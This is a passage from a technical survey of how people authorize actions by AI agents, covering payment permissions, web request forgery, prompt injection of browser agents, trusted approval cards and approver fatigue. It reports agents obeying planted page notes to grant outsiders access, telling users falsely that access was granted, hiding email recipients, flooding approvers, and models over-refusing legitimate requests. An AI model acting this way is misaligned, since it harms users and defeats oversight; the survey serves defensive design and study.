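Suppose the manager gives the agent a standing permission to pay the supplier's current account at most $500 at a time, with three uses and a total of $1,000. Let k be the number of payments already made under the permission and S their sum. If the permission has not expired and the fixed arguments match, the executor allows a payment of a dollars when

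a ≤ 500, k < 3 and S + a ≤ 1,000

The agent proposes three payments in turn:

| Payment | k before | S before | S + a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $420 | 0 | $0 | $420 | Allowed |
| $480 | 1 | $420 | $900 | Allowed |
| $150 | 2 | $900 | $1,050 | Refused |

The $150 payment is below the single-payment limit, and one use remains, but it would take the total $50 over the $1,000 limit. The agent could still pay $100 under the permission, or ask the manager to approve the $150 separately.

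Without the limit on the total, the permission would allow three payments of $500, totaling $1,500. Limiting only the size of each payment would be weaker still, because an agent could split a large payment into any number of smaller ones.

As with a single approval, the executor must check and update k and S in one atomic step. Otherwise, two requests for $480 that arrive together after the first payment could both pass and bring the total to $1,380. If the bank's reply to a payment is lost, the executor should count that payment against both limits until it learns whether the payment went through.

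Several standing permissions can together allow more than the manager intended. Kodathala and colleagues therefore set another limit across all of a user's actions except reading. By default, more than five actions or $200 in ten minutes triggers a new approval card, whatever standing permissions the user has given. Either of the larger payments in the example would exceed $200, so the company would have to raise that limit for its weekly payments to go through without a card.

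### Evidence on standing permissions

One attack in the scripted trials by Kodathala and colleagues tried to extend permission for one recipient to another. Its success rate depended on the simulated approver and on whether the gateway offered standing permissions:

| Simulated approver | Wrong action went through without standing permissions | With standing permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change | 20% | 0% |
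| Sometimes approves without reading | 30% | 70% |

The 20 percent in the first row is how often this approver is assumed to overlook a changed recipient on an ordinary card. With a standing permission, the gateway compared the recipients, so the approver did not have to notice the change.

The careless approver did worse because accepting one card without reading it could now authorize several later actions. The gateway correctly enforced the limits on a permission that the approver should not have granted. Exact limits do not help much if the person accepts the wrong recipient at the start.

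The size of these effects is uncertain because it depends on assumed error rates and on only 20 trials for each combination of scenario, design and randomly varying approver. The direction of both results is more credible because the permission replaces several decisions with one, which helps if the person makes that decision carefully and hurts if they do not.

A product should therefore make one-time approval the default and require a separate choice for a standing permission, as the gateway does with its tick box. The card should also show the total at stake. In the example, a manager who ticks the box while approving a $420 invoice agrees to payments of up to $1,000, and should consider that larger figure before approving.

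## Requests sent by the genuine page or the user's own agent

A bank that checks tokens, origins or same-site cookies gets evidence that a transfer request started on its own page, or at least its own site. All three defenses depend on the genuine page sending only what the customer wants. If an outsider can influence that page, or an agent that operates it, a request the customer never intended can pass every check.

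### Outside scripts in the bank's own page

Script injection, usually called cross-site scripting or XSS, is a flaw that lets an outsider's script run as part of a site's own page. The browser gives this script the same access as the bank's code, so the script can read the token in the transfer form and send requests that carry the bank's origin and the customer's cookie. Barth and colleagues therefore excluded script injection from the threats that CSRF defenses address, and said that a secure site needs defenses against both XSS and CSRF. According to the OWASP guidance that Y-Security reproduces, script injection can defeat every CSRF defense, but tokens are still essential for sites that authenticate users with cookies.

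A forged request can also lead to a malicious script running in the genuine page. In 2008, Google's customizable home page let users add small programs called gadgets, some of which ran with the same access as Google's own pages. Google asked users for approval before adding one. Barth and colleagues found that a forged login could sign a victim in to the attacker's account, where the attacker had already approved a malicious gadget. The gadget's script would then run in the victim's browser as part of Google's site, although the victim had never approved it. After the researchers reported the problem, Google stopped developers from creating new gadgets of this kind.

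### Forged requests from the site's own code

A genuine page can send a forged request even if it contains only the site's own code. This weakness is called client-side CSRF. The first known case affected Facebook in 2018, and *JAW* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2021) was the first systematic study of it.

Many pages send requests through scripts, and a script may take a request's destination or contents from something an outsider can influence, such as the page's URL. The script adds the valid token as usual, and the browser reports the correct origin. The browser also includes same-site cookies, because the site is sending a request to itself. The server therefore has good evidence of which page sent the request, but none of who chose its destination or contents.

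Khodayari and Pellegrino examined all 106 web applications in Bitnami's software catalog. Their tool found 12,701 requests in 87 applications that an outsider might be able to influence. The researchers confirmed that 203 of these requests, in seven applications, allowed real attacks, such as deleting accounts or removing products from an online shop.

The figure of 12,701 requests probably overstates the danger. About 97 percent of them used a value from the page's content, which an attacker would first need some way to change, and the researchers checked only 83 of those by hand. All 203 confirmed cases used the page's address, which is much easier to influence.

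*The Great Request Robbery*, a follow-up by Khodayari, Barber and Pellegrino, covered the 10,000 most popular websites and a wider range of request types. The researchers found vulnerable code on 9.6 percent of the sites and built working demonstrations for 49 of them. Developers can fix the problem in the script by validating the outside value before using it, for example by accepting only destinations on a fixed list.

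### An agent that submits the real form

Suppose the manager's agent pays suppliers through the bank's website in a signed-in browser. The agent loads the bank's real transfer page, which contains a valid token, and submits the form. Even if the account number came from a misleading email, the request has the right token, origin and cookie. As Hossen points out, a defense that ties a request to the genuine form cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

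The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this either, because an agent can read a page on one origin and then act on another, as a person can. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested browsers with built-in agents and found that the browser's enforcement of the policy was not enough to stop unauthorized data flows between origins.

The agent's situation is like client-side CSRF, in which trusted code sends a request that an outsider has shaped. A web developer can fix client-side CSRF by finding the line of script that uses the outside value and adding a check. The agent's problem is harder to fix because an agent has no such line.

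### Access that the task never mentioned

Hossen measured how often agents would complete such requests. The agents used an open-source framework called browser-use and one of two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. They worked on a web server that Hossen ran, with each party on a separate origin. Both scenarios involved an action that gives an outsider continuing access to a user's account or data:

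- In the consent scenario, the user asks only for a summary of a page about a billing export. On another origin, a service's consent page asks whether to give an outside application access to the user's billing account.
- In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. A webhook is an address to which a service automatically sends an account's events, in this case billing events. The user does not name an address.

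In the attack runs, the first page contained a two-sentence note from an outsider that steered the agent toward the consent page or supplied a webhook address. Hossen counted an action as unauthorized if the server recorded an approval or registration that the user's task had not named, whatever the agent reported afterwards. In the authorized control runs, the user's task requested the action and named the application and account, or the webhook address.

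Hossen also tested a check at the service, called the authority envelope gate, which compares each request with the user's task:

| Scenario and model | Unauthorized action completed, no defense | Unauthorized action completed, with the gate | Authorized action completed, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Consent, GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
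| Webhook, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Webhook, GPT-5.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The gate did not change the agents' behavior. They sent the unauthorized request in all 70 gated attack runs, and some tried again after a refusal. The service rejected all 103 requests.

In another 92 runs, Hossen replaced the outsider's note with a harmless one, and no agent sent a request. This suggests the outsider's note caused the unauthorized actions. The evidence is stronger for webhooks, because the harmless guide still linked to the settings page. In the consent scenario, the harmless page had no link to the consent page, so the agent had less opportunity to approve anything.

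The 73 failures come from only a few situations, since each scenario used one note and a fixed task. They show that the agents behaved consistently on these pages, but not how often agents fail on the web. The note's wording and placement affected the results. When an earlier version of the consent pages had a less direct note in a less prominent place, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the approval in 4 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none of 10.

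Hossen's service also let anyone using the signed-in session approve access with a click. A service that required a passkey signature from the user's phone would not have accepted the agent's click alone.

### Comparing the request with the task

The gate starts with an "authority envelope", the set of specific actions that the user's task authorizes. Each entry for a consent request specifies an application and an account, while an entry for a webhook specifies the address. The service receives the envelope before the agent reads any page, so nothing the agent reads can add to it.

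Let E be the envelope and p(r) the details of a request r that the service compares with it. The service completes the request only if

p(r) ∈ E

The summary task in the consent scenario has an empty envelope, so the service rejects any approval. The webhook task also has an empty envelope. The user asked for setup work but did not choose where the billing events should go.

For a consent request, the service takes the application and account from its own record of the pending request, not from the agent. It needs no access to the agent's prompt or reasoning. Hossen tried two ways of producing the envelope and got the same results with both. In one, the scenario's configuration listed the authorized details, as an application might pass them to a service. In the other, ordinary code extracted them from the user's task using fixed patterns.

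The level of detail in the envelope matters, as another control shows. The user asked the agent to approve access for an application called Billing Export Helper to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the consent page requested access to a different account, Billing Workspace. The envelope and the request were therefore

E = {(Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace Archive)}

p(r) = (Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace)

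Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time because the account was wrong. The gate would have accepted it if the envelope had named only the application. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in eight runs and explained that the accounts did not match.

GPT-5.5 had approved access in all eight undefended attack runs, where the task named no account. It may be better at noticing a conflict between two names than at recognizing that nobody authorized the action. This control had only 13 runs across both models, so the difference between them is suggestive but not firmly established.

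The envelope fixes the details of an action, as a bound approval does, but the user sets it before the agent starts and must therefore know those details in advance. The envelope also doesn't limit how many times the agent may act, so a bank that used the gate for payments would still need to mark each authorization as used.

Even when the service refuses a request, the outsider can still influence what the agent reports to the user. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access request. In two others, it wrongly said that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice would give the outsider the access that the gate had refused. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that the user's software treat the agent's summary as text that may contain content from the page.

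### Instructions to the model

Developers could try to enforce the same policy through the agent's prompt. Hossen instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text could not extend this authority. The unauthorized approval still completed in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. One of the ten authorized tasks did not complete, possibly because of the instruction.

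The same instruction worked much better on the earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages labeled the outsider's text as untrusted and used the same standard consent-screen terms as the instruction. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show which cue helped, but it does demonstrate that helpful labels in a test can make an instruction seem more reliable than it is. The gate stopped every attack on both versions.

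More specific instructions can help when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4, on business requests that the company's policies and records either allowed or prohibited. Each task came in two versions with the same request but different records. The best of 11 model configurations completed the work in the authorized version and avoided harm in the other for 59.8 percent of the pairs.

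The researchers chose these tasks partly for their difficulty, so models would probably do better on ordinary office work. The GPT 6.2 configurations refused between 31.8 and 45.2 percent of legitimate requests, while the Gemini 4 configurations often opened protected records before checking whether they were allowed to. In a separate set of 12 tasks about access to protected records, four models had success rates between 30.6 and 86.1 percent. Telling them which checks to make raised each model's rate to at least 97.2 percent.

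Zhao and Lin assumed that the company's records were trustworthy and did not test prompt injection. Their results suggest that models can apply a rule well once the facts to check have been identified. Hossen's results suggest that a model may still fail when a page contains a conflicting account of what the task requires. A service-side check avoids this problem because the service compares fixed values and does not interpret the page.

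### Newer models

Hossen ran the experiments in June 2026, and models have improved since. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, reports no successful attacks on the model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

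Given these results, the strongest current models would probably do much better than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hossen's scenarios. However, no replication with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026, and a model that does well on other prompt injection tests may still mishandle these consent pages.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a study of coding agents, provides some related evidence. It compared a page of written rules placed in software projects with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. The agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, ran in October 2026 with their usual permission prompts turned off.

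In 90 runs behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request in five, and the gate blocked all of them. All five came from OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. Three occurred without the written rules and two with them, which is too few to show whether the rules helped. Because of a script error, Dhuri never tested the rules without the gate at these boundaries.

Another group of runs had neither the gate nor the security rules. In 7 of these 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the mock service. The service refused three of these requests. In two of the 15 runs that contained a planted instruction, an agent sent an access token to the address given in the instruction. Failures were uncommon but still occurred. A service also cannot choose which model its users' agents run, so a check at the service protects users of older and cheaper models too.

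### Vague tasks and alternative routes

The gate blocks legitimate work when the user leaves out details. If the manager asks an agent to "pay invoice 1187" without naming an amount or account, the task does not authorize any particular payment. A bank that applied Hossen's rule would refuse payment to the supplier's correct account as well as to the account in the misleading email.

In Hossen's design, the user would have to restate the task with the missing details. For a payment, showing the manager an approval card for the exact call may be more practical. Trusted accounting software could also fill in the amount and account before the agent starts, as long as outsiders cannot change the supplier's record.

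The experiments do not show how often users would face this extra work. Every webhook address listed in a guide belonged to the attacker, so refusing was always correct. The successful authorized runs used tasks written in a form that the extraction code recognized. Code that interpreted ordinary requests would make mistakes, and the gate would then refuse actions the user wanted or allow actions the user did not want.

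The envelope must also cover every detail that matters. Hossen's gate checked only that the submitted scope of access (what the application could do with the account) matched the scope in the pending request. It did not compare that scope with the user's task. An outside application normally chooses the scope it asks for, so a real service would need to include the scope in the envelope.

Like an approval prompt, the gate protects only the routes that include it. In the experiment, the agent had only one way to approve access or register a webhook, but a real service might offer the same actions through a second settings page or an API.

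Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, raise another objection to policies that check only whether a task permits a request. Such a policy does not detect whether untrusted text influenced a request it allows. The objection matters most when the envelope leaves some details of the request unspecified. If the manager authorizes a payment of up to $500 to the supplier, an email could still influence the amount. If the envelope fixes the amount, account and invoice, the email can change little except the timing.

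SPIDES puts its check in the agent's harness and tracks where text comes from. It hides untrusted text from the model that chooses actions and asks the user before such text can influence an action on a site where the user has an account. In tests on 28 linked websites, it blocked every attack, even when the researchers let the attacker control the output of any model that had read untrusted text. It completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The design doesn't require a list of authorized actions, but website operators must label the untrusted or confidential parts of their pages.

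### How the service learns the task

Hossen's test server received the envelope directly. A real service has to identify sessions operated by an agent and obtain the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. If the agent supplied the envelope after reading the misleading email, it could include the wrong account, and the request would match the envelope exactly.

Even the user's side of a conversation may contain text the user did not write. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, in which one agent can delegate work to another. The first agent writes the second agent's instructions, and the software delivers them in the position normally reserved for a user's request. Text recalled from memory can appear there too. Software that treated everything in that position as the user's task could therefore give authority to text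 the first agent had copied from a web page.

The paper's own gate derives authority only from messages that the user actually sent, and updates it when the user gives a new task. Fixing the policy at the first request would prevent the agent from doing anything the user asked for later. The harness can keep the user's messages in a store that the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, the gate must verify them cryptographically, with keys that the agent cannot reach. The evaluation used replayed AgentDojo sessions and did not cover reports from other agents or memory carried between sessions.

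The task also has to reach an outside service. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a mandate, a statement that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. The mandate specifies the agent's credential, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Each request the agent signs includes a digest of the mandate and the requested action. The request also indicates whether the agent is relying on the mandate or on a person's approval of that specific action. If it relies on a specific approval, the request includes the person's signature.

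If the manager's mandate named a payment of $420 to the supplier's current account, a payment service could reject a request that named the account from the email. A mandate that allowed "supplier payments" would be too vague for the service to do this.

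## Showing the approver the action that will run

A valid signature on an approval proves that the manager's phone signed a particular payment, but the manager may have meant to approve a different one. Web developers face a similar problem in clickjacking, in which a user clicks a genuine button without knowing what it does.

### A genuine button in a misleading setting

In clickjacking, an outside page loads another site's page in an invisible frame and lays it over something harmless. In an example from PortSwigger's *Clickjacking (UI redressing)*, a visitor clicks to win a prize but actually presses a hidden button that makes a payment on another site. The user really does press the site's own button, whereas in request forgery the user never touches the target site.

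A synchronizer token does not prevent this, because the page in the frame came from the bank and contains a valid token. An origin check doesn't help, since the bank's page sends the request. Setting the session cookie to Lax or Strict often helps, because the browser then leaves the cookie out when another site's page loads the bank's page in a frame, and the customer appears signed out. But the browser still includes the cookie if the outer page is on one of the bank's subdomains, such as the old blog.

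*Clickjacking*, by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, attributes the attack to the user seeing a sensitive part of an interface out of context. The main defense is a response header that specifies which sites may frame the page. PortSwigger recommends the "frame-ancestors" directive of Content Security Policy, because browsers support the older X-Frame-Options header inconsistently. An approval page has no reason to appear inside another site, so it can forbid all framing, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does.

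A manager could also approve the wrong payment if a second approval card replaced the first just as they reached for the button. The University of Maryland course slides *07 modern web security* describe a defense in which the browser ignores clicks for a few milliseconds after the target changes. The gateway's approval page avoids the problem by never rebuilding a card that is already on the screen.

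These measures protect a genuine page from interference by another page. They don't help when the approval card itself is wrong, which is a greater danger with agents because the agent often writes it.

### What you see is what you sign

Designers of signing systems use "what you see is what you sign" to mean that the screen must show exactly what the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, aim to guarantee this with their own screen, which an attacker who controls the user's computer cannot change.

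A passkey alone does not provide this guarantee, because the manager sees only the approval page and not what the phone signs.

The formal analysis by Kodathala and colleagues therefore separates two conclusions that someone might draw from a signature:

- The manager's phone signed the digest of this payment.
- The manager approved this payment.

If the manager registered the phone properly, the first conclusion holds even when the page is misleading. The second also requires that the page display the card matching the challenge and that the manager decide from the card's trusted fields, not the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed either of these two assumptions from their Tamarin model, Tamarin found a case in which the phone signed one action while the manager believed they were approving another.

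They also modeled a design in which the agent writes the card. The phone's signature still matched the executed call, but the person might not have approved that call. An auditor who later checked only the signature would find nothing wrong.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe the same weakness in the prompts of agents that operate a browser. The description that the user sees, σ, often comes from a label on the page, ℓ, and text from the model, m:

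σ = f(ℓ, m)

An outsider may influence both. The description should depend instead on the true parameters of the action, θ(a), and the user's instruction, I:

σ = g(θ(a), I)

Trusted code has to compute this description and display it where neither the page nor the agent can alter it.

### Rules for an approval card

Building the card from the call is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent still chooses the call's contents. An agent could, for example, give an argument a name that looks like one of the gateway's own labels. Kodathala and colleagues follow six rules to keep such contents from misleading the approver:

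| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Put every value in quotation marks and show its type | Two different calls that produce the same card |
| Mark invisible characters, collapse long blank stretches and shorten long values, with a button to expand them | Important text that is hidden or far down the screen |
| Keep argument names in their own section, each with a fixed prefix | An argument name that passes for a trusted label |
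| List every recipient, account, file path and web address in the title | A second recipient in a field the approver might skip |
| Flag any command that contains program code | A small program that looks like an ordinary argument |
| Collapse the agent's explanation and label it untrusted | A decision based on the agent's words |

The card for invoice 1187 would show the amount and the full account number in its title, and the invoice number among the arguments. If the agent took the account number from the misleading email and wrongly said it was paying the supplier's usual account, the title would still show the new account. The gateway checks every recipient against earlier ones, so a separate line would warn that the company had never paid this account before.

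The warning matters because few managers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. An accurate card doesn't help much unless it also shows that the account number is new.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address. The agent's description is accurate but omits the hidden copy. The trusted card shows both addresses in its title. All 15 language models that judged this request approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

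### Recovering the action from a web page

A gateway can build an approval card from the named arguments that a payment tool receives. A browser agent may propose only to click a certain button, and the effect of the click depends on the form behind it. The button's label is a poor guide to that effect because the page's author wrote it. On one of the test pages by Irshad and colleagues, a button that appears to save a draft sends a transfer.

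Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form's destination, recipient, amount and any attached file. The browser displays these on a Verifiable Action Card in its own interface, outside the web page, so the page cannot cover or restyle them. The default choice is to deny the action.

The card shows a warning if the recipient or amount does not appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information. Just before the browser sends the form, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and stops if either has changed.

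The researchers tested 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on web pages they had built, with several models and 293 runs in all:

| Confirmation before the action | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program made the decisions in place of people, and its rule depended on the type of prompt. It refused the ordinary prompt only if the label named an alarming action that was not in the task, but refused the new card whenever there was a warning. The zero therefore means that the software put a warning on every attack that reached the approval step, or stopped the action afterwards. It does not measure how often people would heed the warning, which the researchers want to test in a user study.

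The models were mostly from 2025, and current ones would probably follow fewer planted instructions. They might not do better on the disguised forms, because the agent never saw the hidden fields. It did what the user had asked, but the page sent the result elsewhere.

The card is also accurate only if the code interprets the form correctly. The code identifies recipients and amounts from the names and formats of the fields, which the page's author chooses, so an unusual form could produce an incomplete card. The final comparison mainly checks the recipient and amount, so it could miss a change in the invoice number. The digest in Kodathala's gateway covers every argument, but that gateway needs a structured call as input.

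### Simulated and model approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also tested no people. They measured the card's effect using language models and simple programs in the role of approver.

The first set of experiments replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an unwanted action from AgentDojo. The compromised agent requested the unwanted action and described it as the one the user expected. When the agent wrote the approval card, the attack succeeded 54 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 42 to 65). With the trusted card, it succeeded 3 percent of the time (0 to 11), and only through actions that the company's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

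The simulated approver checked the whole card against the action the task called for. The researchers consider it better than any person, so 3 percent is a best case. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen. The trusted card made no difference to this approver, and the attack again succeeded 54 percent of the time. Removing the explanation from the card reduced that to 5 percent.

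Showing only part of the call was also risky. When the card showed only the payee and amount, 20 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 6 percent for the full card. The shorter card omitted details such as an email's subject, body and extra recipients. In this comparison, the agent's descriptions were honest, and the simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a change.

The researchers then gave 23 attacks and 11 harmless but similar-looking requests to 15 language models from nine vendors. The models caught 30 percent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 percent when shown the trusted card. Every model caught at least 90 percent with the card, and none caught more than 52 percent without it.

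Most of this gap arises because the description lacks the information needed to detect an attack, not because the models judge poorly. When the agent added a hidden recipient, forged its description or buried part of an argument, the models caught none of the attacks from the description because it showed no sign of them. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions. When shown the card, the models caught every attack of these three kinds. Their lowest detection rate with the card was 88 percent, for attacks in which the agent openly replaced a value with another plausible one.

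The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the experiment, which used placeholder text instead of real documents in the bodies of messages and files. This text appeared on the card but not in the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned it, and without those the rate would have been about 2 percent. The placeholder text does not explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92 percent if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

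The agent's explanation had little effect on the models' decisions, unlike those of the trusting program. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. We don't know whether it would influence people more, so hiding it by default seems sensible.

### How well people judge requests

An accurate card can still lack the information a person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file's name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

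The researchers tested four interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant decided on six prohibited and six legitimate requests, which gave 960 decisions:

| What the participant saw | Prohibited requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
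| The arguments, the user's original rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's rule at the top and a sentence about the combined effect above the buttons. In the auditor example, the sentence states that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, but it doesn't label the action a violation. Participants could open the recorded events behind the sentence.

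Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it differently is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced approvals of prohibited requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants made the same number of mistakes with both interfaces, 7 out of 30.

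The 43.3 percent for exact arguments is not evidence of carelessness, since two thirds of the prohibited requests were wrong only because of earlier steps, which that interface did not show. For the same reason, a card like the one Kodathala and colleagues designed would not reveal the problem with the auditor's file, however carefully the person read the card.

A much larger but less controlled dataset comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, but 35 percent of the commands that reached outside the project, for example to read stored passwords or keys.

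Players did worst on commands that ran a script by name. The command looked routine, and the harmful part was in the script, which the game displayed in a log just above the prompt. Players approved 52.5 percent of these attacks, compared with 28.4 percent of similar attacks without a script. A card that showed the script's contents next to the buttons might help players catch more of them, though the game did not include one.

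Players also blocked safe commands, refusing 45 percent of requests to delete old build files, a common and harmless step. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Scoring players only on missed attacks would therefore favor those who refuse everything.

Wauters points out that the game differed from ordinary work. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the players were under time pressure and knew they were being tested. The time pressure probably made them less accurate, but the frequent threats and knowing about the test probably made them more alert than a developer at work.

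A study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) came closer to ordinary conditions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

These testers were using a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own code. They caught about one threat in seven when they weren't expecting any, compared with about two in three for the game's players, who were expecting threats. The two groups also saw different commands and interfaces, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. But studies in which a third or a half of the requests are bad probably overstate how well people catch bad requests in everyday use.

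### Fatigue and repeated requests

People pay less attention as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have turned them off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

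A compromised agent can exploit the approver's mistakes by asking repeatedly. If each bad request has an independent probability p of approval, the chance that at least one of n requests passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, the approver catches nine bad requests in ten. The chance that at least one bad request is approved is still 88 percent if there are twenty, and 27 percent if there are three. These figures assume that each decision is independent, which real decisions are not. A manager who has just refused a strange payment may look harder at the next one, or may get tired and approve it.

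Limiting the number of requests helps only if the approver is careful. In Anthropic's study, 86.4 percent of dangerous commands got through. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would get through 99.7 percent of the time.

The gateway by Kodathala and colleagues allows one open approval card per session and three per user. It also merges identical requests and locks out a requester after three refusals. In simulations with an approver who sometimes missed a change, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded without these limits and succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time with them. None of the seven agent runtimes where the researchers could measure this had any limit by default.

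Asking about fewer actions is another way to reduce fatigue. The researchers simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely:

| When the gateway asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

With the third policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that the gateway allowed without asking. Fewer prompts made the simulated approver more reliable, but more attacks bypassed the approver. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed fatigue rate, so the experiment does not identify a best policy.

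People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans because they want a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

### Rules and models in place of prompts

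If people catch so little, software could make more of the decisions. Some of them need no judgment. For example, a program can check whether a payment is under a limit or whether a file contains data from a restricted source.

Hossain and colleagues tested such a check by letting the monitor behind their ledger block actions on its own. The monitor records where each file's contents came from and compares that record with the user's rule. Two small open models completed prohibited actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the check, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the check, each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But when the monitor's records were incomplete and it blocked whatever it could not assess, only 76.7 percent of legitimate runs finished.

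Other decisions depend on what the user meant, which fixed rules capture poorly. Claude Code's auto mode has a model make these decisions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although a configuration for health data still started with manual approval.

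In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code within the project. A classifier model then decides whether the user authorized each remaining action. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. This is a stricter version of the rule that sets the agent's explanation apart on a card. Anthropic found that including the agent's text and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions the user had not authorized. The models that Kodathala and colleagues tested ignored the agent's explanation, but they were given one short, labeled passage, not a whole session.

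In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review its decisions would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic's other evidence is less direct. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so the models themselves provided most of the protection.

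Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. In March he had argued that model-based protections are unreliable because they do not always give the same answer, and said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access far more. Later in August, Willison (2026) discussed a researcher's report of getting past auto mode and agreed that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox.

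Wang and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping people involved. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. Some of the information needed for a decision is also known only to the user, so even a perfect model could not infer it. As evidence, they cite their April 2026 survey, in which none of 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The spread of auto mode has since weakened that evidence.

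The argument about missing information is stronger. In an early test, auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

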